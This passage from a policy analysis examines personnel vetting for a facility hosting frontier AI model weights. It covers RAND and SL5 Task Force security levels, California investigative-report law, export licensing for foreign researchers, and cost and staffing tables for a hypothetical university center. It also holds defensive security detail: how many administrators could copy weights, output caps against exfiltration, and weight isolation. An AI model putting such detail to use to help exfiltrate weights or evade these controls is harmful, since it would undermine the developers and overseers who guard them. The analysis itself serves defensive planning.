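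- Congress could create a new power to investigate people with access to frontier weights, as it did for dangerous pathogens in 2002. Nothing would then depend on classification, and the law could admit foreign citizens, as the pathogen law does.

The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases recently took about eight months on average. A company that relied on government vetting would therefore have to put its staff forward before it knew it needed them cleared.

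The two systems could work together. The Task Force says the private tiers would benefit greatly from government information, even if the company kept the final decision. The company would get the missing records without the government having to clear anyone, but only if agencies were willing to share them.

### California's law on investigative reports

State law limits private vetting too. Most leading American developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to report on a person's character, reputation or way of life. According to the Just Security article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the employer's main duties are to tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission, and let the applicant request a copy of the report.

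The applicant's right to a copy of the report can reveal what investigators know. Suppose an outside firm learns that an applicant's former business partner has close ties to a foreign intelligence service. An applicant who reads this in the report may guess who told the investigators, and if he is working for that service, he can warn it. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the act can therefore stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all. He argued that no company should share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate.

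The right also protects honest applicants, who cannot correct a claim they never see. Reports can confuse people with similar names, and a foreign business partner may turn out to be a cousin in an unrelated trade. The Department of Energy lists its concerns in a letter before it denies a clearance, so a secret private check would leave an engineer at a start-up with fewer rights than an engineer at a weapons laboratory.

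Lyons's objection applies most clearly to reports from outside firms. A company that uses its own staff to interview references and research foreign ties avoids most of the act, although California also requires employers to hand over certain public records they collect themselves. Large developers could afford such a team, but a university computing center probably could not. The University of California's campuses, which seem to be covered by the act, would probably depend on a vendor.

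The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists whether companies can carry out the monitoring the task force proposes under California's privacy and investigative-report laws and Illinois's biometric data law. The Illinois law restricts how private organizations collect fingerprints and face scans, which a secure machine room might use to identify staff. It exempts state agencies, so the University of Illinois would probably have more freedom to collect this data than a private company in the state.

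Just Security suggests two ways around the California act. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override the conflicting state procedures for a small, defined set of AI jobs and leave the rest of the law in place. A bare recommendation would protect sources, but the company could not judge the strength of the evidence, and the employee would have no specific claims to answer. Such a system would need an appeal to someone allowed to see the file.

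### Vetting people who are not citizens

The choice between private and government vetting would affect foreign researchers most. Just Security cites an estimate that in July 2023 about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated abroad. Some are now citizens, so the share without citizenship is lower. The Task Force lists among its unsolved problems how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

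Export law already governs some of these people's access. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The Department lifted the restriction on June 30, after about two weeks of negotiation.

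A hosting facility with foreign students would have faced the same problem overnight. Just Security recommends that developers prepare for a repeat with technology control plans, which defense contractors, chip makers and universities have used for decades. A plan sets out who may access controlled technology, how the organization screens those people, and how it protects the rooms and computers. The article also recommends that AI companies log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

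The article bases its screening on "substantive contacts," a test from the rules on exporting defense technology. The test is whether a person regularly travels to certain countries, stays in contact with their agents or citizens, has continuing business or financial ties there, or behaves in other ways that suggest a risk of diversion. Nationality alone is not a bar under those rules. Most of the researchers have foreign relatives and foreign passports, so their behavior is a better way to distinguish among them.

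Just Security proposes matching the depth of each check to the employee's access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. People who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would go through a review of their contacts. The few who could move the raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire. The company would judge them by the national guidelines for security clearances and keep checking them afterward.

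Vetting would not remove every legal barrier. When a role needs a license, the employer must apply for each person and keep them away from the controlled work until the license is granted. Some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for citizens of China, which produces more foreign-trained elite AI researchers than any other country. The government's policy is to refuse Chinese citizens licenses for defense technology. Just Security therefore expects developers to exclude some employees from particular work, such as tests that try to draw weapons information out of a model, but still let them use models in general.

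### The June 2026 memorandum on national security and AI

On June 5, 2026, a week before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure advanced AI, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The partnerships could include help with personnel vetting, as well as threat intelligence, joint exercises in which a team plays the attacker, shared research, and better physical and computer security.

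The 120 days ended on October 3. No agency appears to have announced a vetting partnership since, though agencies could have made unpublicized arrangements. The memorandum is an instruction from the president to his own officials, so it cannot create a new kind of clearance or override California law. Officials could still help companies under existing powers, for example by briefing them on how foreign services recruit AI staff. It is less clear whether officials could also compare an applicant's name with intelligence files and tell the company the result.

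Companies have reasons to hesitate. The same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. A developer in a dispute with the government over military use of its models might not want that government's advice on which engineers to trust. Foreign employees might also be wary. Just Security cites a report in the technology news site The Information that officials had considered barring foreign staff at American developers from frontier models before the industry objected.

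The offer covers companies, so a university that hosted a developer's weights would probably need the developer to request help for the university's administrators. A national laboratory is better placed because the Department of Energy was among the agencies that received the instruction and already reviews foreign nationals who work at its sites.

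## How much screening each role would need if a facility held frontier weights

RAND and the SL5 Task Force wrote their vetting rules for AI companies, where most people near the weights are employees. A hosting facility also has students, visiting researchers and vendors' engineers, so it has to decide which rule applies to whom. A hypothetical university center shows how that might work.

Suppose the center keeps one copy of a frontier model's weights, 2 terabytes in size, and 400 people work on or around its machine:

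- 8 weight custodians, who load, move and copy the weights
- 25 system administrators
- 40 vendor engineers, cleaners and guards
- 327 researchers and students, of whom 27 retrain the model or study its internal workings and 300 only send it questions

All of these numbers are assumptions.

The center should grade its jobs by sensitivity before it chooses any checks. Federal agencies already do this under rules from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM 2017), which have them place each national security position at one of three sensitivity levels according to how much damage its holder could do. Access to classified information is only one factor. By that test, a student who replaces failed drives at night holds a more sensitive position than a famous professor who only sends the model questions.

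In the next three tables, a dagger (†) marks the words before it, back to the last semicolon, as an inference. The rest comes from RAND for SL3 and SL4, and from the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues for SL5.

### SL3: criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees

| Role | Access | Initial check | Continuing check | Two-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 custodians | Can copy the weights | Background check; references and foreign ties† | Extensive screening every six months | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy |
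| 25 administrators | Rest of the cluster only† | Background check; references and foreign ties† | Extensive screening every six months | Two people approve changes to sensitive code |
| 40 vendor and building staff | No outside service can reach the weights | Employer's check, to the center's standard† | Yearly recheck† | Escort in the machine room† |
| 27 researchers who retrain or study the model | Own code with capped output, or an isolated network | Background check; references and foreign ties† | Extensive screening every six months | Security staff review sensitive actions first |
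| 300 researchers who send questions | Text in, text out | Background check for employees; same check for other students† | Automated monitoring of queries | None† |

RAND does not define "extensive screening." A sensible starting point would be the background review that universities run for people who work with strong radioactive sources, which covers the past seven years. Later rounds could cover only what has changed. Six months is a short interval between checks. Thiergart and colleagues planned for a much stronger attacker, yet they would repeat checks only every 13 to 18 months and rely more on monitoring in between. Both intervals are based on expert judgment.

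With ordinary accounts, all 25 administrators could override the permissions on the weights folder. This would bring the number of people who could copy the weights to 33, and RAND's limit is 20. The developer's own staff also count toward that limit. More vetting would not help, because the limit applies no matter how trustworthy people are. The center would have to put the weights on a separate system that most of its administrators cannot log in to.

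The 27 researchers who work on the model itself could write their own code if the system limited how much data came out. RAND suggests a total limit per year of less than 1 percent of the size of the weights, which here is 20 gigabytes, or about 740 megabytes a year for each researcher. It also suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per person, but at this center those quotas would add up to 324 gigabytes a year. The center should cap the group's total as well as each person's share. RAND also advises assuming that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, because weights can be compressed and part of a model may be dangerous by itself.

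RAND also assumes a much larger security team than most university centers have. At SL3, it calls for at least two dozen security staff or 5 percent of the organization's headcount, whichever is larger. This center would need 24, almost as many as it has administrators. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost $3.6 million a year, more than any of the vetting would. A center could probably afford this only by sharing a team with its university or the developer, and the shared team would need vetting too.

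### SL4: ordinary operations by capable states

| Role | Access | Initial check | Continuing check | Two-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 custodians | Inside the protected system | As at SL3; clearance-style investigation† | Reliability program with some monitoring | Even two people need further approval to enter |
| 25 administrators | Outside the protected system† | As at SL3; interview† | Insider-threat program to federal standards | Changes to the query software wait about 24 hours for review |
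| 40 vendor and building staff | Outside companies barred; the center's own cleaners too† | As at SL3† | Log of every entry | None, since nobody enters† |
| 27 researchers who retrain or study the model | Queries and limited retraining through special hardware | As at SL3; interview† | Insider-threat program to federal standards | A custodian approves each experiment† |
| 300 researchers who send questions | Queries through the same hardware | As at SL3 | Alerts on any unfamiliar behavior | None† |

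For people with direct access to the weights, RAND recommends a program comparable to the military's Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons. It would include some monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. The center could manage this for eight custodians who work together every day, but it would be much harder for the 27 researchers, whose supervisors may seldom see them.

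With the special hardware, most of those researchers would not have to join the reliability program. The hardware accepts requests to run the model and, if necessary, to retrain it, but it does not run arbitrary code. Someone who wants to record the model's internal activity in detail would therefore have to work inside the protected system and join the program.

Under the ban on outside companies, a storage vendor's engineer could not enter the protected system to repair it, so the center would need its own staff to make repairs. The custodians would probably have to clean the room themselves.

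RAND expects a security team of about 100 people at SL4. At the same assumed salary, that team would cost a center of 400 people $15 million a year. A university center is unlikely to build such a team for one hosted model, so SL4 probably requires a large laboratory or a developer that supplies the security staff.

### SL5: top-priority operations by the strongest states

Thiergart and colleagues define their tiers in a separate document, so every tier in this table except the first is a guess based on the short descriptions in the draft.

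| Role and likely tier | Access | Initial check | Continuing check | Two-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 custodians, SenL-5 | Secure area without an escort | Disclosure form and interviews | Rescreening every 13 months; intensive monitoring | Two people always present; a custodian in every weight operation |
| 25 administrators, SenL-4† | Secure area with an escort | Disclosure form and interviews | Rescreening at least every 18 months | Custodian escort |
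| 40 vendor and building staff, SenL-1† | Secure area with an escort | Disclosure form | Rescreening every 18 months; periodic criminal checks | Custodian escort; log of activity |
| 27 researchers who retrain or study the model, SenL-3† | Submit experiments for testing and signing | Disclosure form | Rescreening at least every 18 months; reports of foreign contacts | Custodian escort at the terminal; second signer† |
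| 300 researchers who send questions, SenL-1† | Terminals inside the secure area | Disclosure form | Rescreening every 18 months | Custodian escort |

The last row differs most from SL3 and SL4. In the draft, every terminal with a network path to protected information must be inside a secure area that only SenL-5 staff may enter alone. Read literally, this rule would require a custodian in the room whenever a student asks the model a question.

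Eight custodians could not escort many people. Covering one post around the clock takes about five full-time employees, each working roughly 34 hours a week, so eight custodians supply about 270 hours. Keeping two of them in a terminal room for 50 hours a week would use 100 of those hours. If the pair could watch 20 visitors at once, each of the 327 researchers would get about three hours a week at a terminal. The custodians would also have to escort the administrators and load the weights. They could not keep a pair on duty around the clock, which takes ten people.

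RAND describes another way to let people outside use a model at SL5. The weights would stay in sealed, tamperproof devices that could answer queries but not release the weights. Students could then work from their own desks. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and listed many unsolved design questions.

The entries for SL4 and SL5 are less settled than those for SL3 because RAND's experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The most controversial measures were those that reduce productivity and collaboration the most.

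### Vetting everyone or isolating the weights

The center could let researchers use the weights like other files and investigate everyone with access to the system. Or it could isolate the weights on a separate machine that eight custodians run, and let researchers query the model only through software that returns its answers. Only the custodians would then need the most thorough investigation.

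The cost comparison uses a price and a waiting time for each kind of check. The price of the light check comes from UT Austin's fees for checking criminal records, one degree and past employment. For the deep check, the price is a round number for a Top Secret investigation, and the waiting time is the government's recent average for the fastest 90 percent of cases. The price of the middle check is a guess.

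| Check | What it covers | Assumed price | Assumed wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | Clearance-style questionnaire, records and interviews | $5,000 | Eight months |
| Middle | Seven years of employment, references and foreign ties | $500 | Four weeks |
| Light | Criminal record, degree and past employment | $62 | One week |

Suppose also that each year the center replaces a third of its researchers, along with one custodian, three administrators and ten vendor or building staff. It then has 123 new people to check annually.

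| | Investigate everyone | Isolate the weights |
|---|---|---|
| People who can open the weights | 360 | 8 |
| First round of checks | 400 deep | 8 deep, 52 middle, 340 light |
| Cost of the first round | $2,000,000 | about $87,000 |
| Checks on newcomers each year | 123 deep, $615,000 | 1 deep, 12 middle, 110 light, about $18,000 |
| Rescreening every six months, at $500 a time | $400,000 a year | $60,000 a year, for 60 people |
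| Newcomers waiting at any time | about 82 | about 4 |

In the second design, the 52 middle checks are for the administrators and the 27 researchers who retrain or study the model. If those researchers need to open the weights themselves, 35 people need the deep check. The first round then costs about $209,000, and each of the 27 waits eight months.

Much of the difference in price comes from the depth of the checks. The center could give all 400 people the middle check for $200,000 and finish each one in about four weeks. But 360 people could still copy the weights, far more than RAND allows at SL3. If each had a 0.2 percent chance of being a malicious insider, the illustrative figure in the two-person calculation, the chance that at least one of them was malicious would be about 51 percent. Vetting that halved each person's risk would lower it to 30 percent. Among the eight custodians,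 the chance would be 1.6 percent without any vetting.

Isolation has requirements that the table leaves out. The center has to buy or set aside a separate machine and build the query software, and the custodians have to be good administrators as well as trustworthy. If eight custodians cannot run the machine, some of the 25 administrators will need the deep check too. The query software becomes the most important thing to protect, since anyone who can change it may be able to reach the weights, so changes to it should need a custodian's approval.

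A researcher who only sends questions can still misuse the model, such as for help with a cyberattack. A light check gives little information about that risk, so the center would need to monitor queries, and the developer would probably want to see the monitoring results. For a university at SL3, isolating the weights is still the better design, because most of its researchers never need to open them.

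### Researchers who are not citizens

Many of the people best qualified to work on the model could not get a US clearance because they are not US citizens. For years, students on temporary visas have earned more than half of American doctorates in computer science. Just Security cites a talent tracker from the research group MacroPolo in which 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had a first degree from China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The tracker's figures are for education rather than citizenship, but the two overlap heavily. If half of the center's 327 researchers were foreign citizens, requiring everyone to have a clearance would exclude about 164 people.

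The best approach is to match each person's check to their access and to judge people by their contacts and conduct. Under Just Security's proposal, the 300 researchers who send the model questions would normally need only the lightest check, the 27 who retrain or study it would need a review of their foreign contacts, and the eight custodians would need to complete a detailed questionnaire.

A nationality rule would exclude a doctoral student from China who has no outside income, but miss an American administrator who receives consulting fees from a company controlled by a foreign military. A review of contacts would cover both, if they answer truthfully.

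Such a review is still harder on some nationalities. Regular travel to certain countries counts as a contact, so a Chinese student who visits her parents every summer will face more questions than a Canadian who does the same. The reviewer should ask about events on the trips, such as a meeting with officials or an offer of money, and record the reasons for refusing anyone access. A private reviewer is also unlikely to be able to check the answers in the student's home country, so the facility has to rely more on limiting what she can copy.

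The facility would also need an export license for each foreign researcher in some jobs. Isolating the weights would mean fewer license applications if officials controlled only access to the weights, but probably not if they controlled any use of the model, as the Commerce Department did for two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

If Congress required everyone who handles weights to be a cleared citizen, the rule would cover eight jobs in the isolated design and 360 in the other design. Immigration law would generally stop the center from adopting such a rule just because a developer preferred it.

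### Appointments that end before the investigation does

An eight-month investigation would take two-thirds of a one-year visiting appointment and about 13 percent of a five-year doctorate. Even the four-week check would take 40 percent of a ten-week summer project.

Most of these people don't need the deep check if the center isolates the weights. A summer student could start sending questions to the model after a week without ever opening the weights. For longer appointments, the center can start the check before the person arrives. Doctoral students usually accept offers by mid-April and arrive in late August, which leaves about four months, enough for the middle check but not the deep one.

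The center could also accept a recent check from another university, as licensees can under the rules for radioactive sources. The two universities would first have to agree on what the check covers. Accepting each other's checks would help most with visiting researchers, who may move between several facilities in a few years.

People on short appointments also leave often, and the center has to end access for about 123 people every year. At SL3, RAND recommends that nobody have permanent access and that people renew their permissions periodically. If every account expired on the last day of its owner's appointment, a former student would lose access to the project folder even if the professor forgot to remove it.

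Permanent staff face the same delay. There are few reliable public figures on how long jobs for cleared administrators stay vacant, but when a new hire has no clearance, the vacancy lasts at least roughly as long as the investigation. If the center gave administrators the deep check and three left each year, an average of two of the 25 posts would be empty or held by someone whose check was unfinished. Losing one of eight custodians would disrupt work more, because the others already have to work in pairs.

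A center that runs its own vetting can investigate ten people and give eight of them access, so that a replacement is ready, but a national laboratory cannot build such a reserve with Q clearances.

### Whether vetting drives researchers away

Researchers who dislike intrusive questions can study openly released models without any check, or join a company that pays more. Just Security notes that China also recruits AI researchers, including people with no ties to the country, through programs such as Qiming. It predicts that policies that make foreign researchers unwelcome will push them abroad but does not estimate how many would leave.

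The closest evidence on whether screening deters researchers comes from biology, and it is inconclusive. The number of scientists publishing on anthrax and Ebola grew after Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens, but a surge in federal funding could have hidden any loss of people who disliked the checks. Universities warned that fingerprinting would keep students away from research reactors, but this is weak evidence because the universities would have had to pay for the checks.

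The number of researchers who would leave over screening probably depends on how much the center asks and of whom. Suppose that one in ten would rather leave than undergo a deep investigation. The center would lose about 33 people if it investigated everyone, and about three if it investigated only the 27 who retrain or study the model. Those three might be among its best, since interpretability researchers are scarce.

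A center can make the checks easier to accept without weakening them. It can publish the questions and the findings that would disqualify someone, keep the answers from the applicant's professor, and let a refused applicant see the reasons and appeal. Students should also know about the check before they choose a research topic, because a second-year student who fails it after joining a project could lose a year of work.

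### Where a national laboratory starts ahead

A weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos already has cleared administrators, guards, a personnel security office and an insider-threat program, all of which the invented university would have to put in place. It can also call on federal investigators, who can see records that commercial vendors cannot. NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum, directs the laboratory's parent department to help companies with security.

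Some proposals for the highest security levels build on this head start. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes data centers that the government would own and run through public-private partnerships, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Only vetted people needed to operate the building could enter. The plan would begin with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch. The full-scale version would cost tens of billions of dollars.

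Nevo also wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to design screening for AI staff that does not slow hiring too much. He thinks this may require exceptions to employment law and cites nuclear regulation, which requires the fingerprint checks at university reactors, as a precedent.

The laboratory has less of an advantage when an unclassified model runs on an open machine, because a new administrator cannot get a clearance just for protecting the weights. Its existing clearance holders are useful, but most already have other work. The Department's insider-threat monitoring has also focused on classified networks.

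An open-science laboratory such as Berkeley Lab, where most staff need no federal badge, starts with nearly the same staff screening as a university. The main additions are the Department of Energy's review of foreign nationals and the option of public trust positions, neither of which would normally cover an American graduate student.

A university may be able to set up screening for weight custodians faster than a national laboratory. If it already uses strong radioactive sources, it has an official who approves people for unescorted access, and it could extend a similar review to eight custodians by changing its own policy. A national laboratory that wanted its own test for the same eight people might first need the Department's approval.
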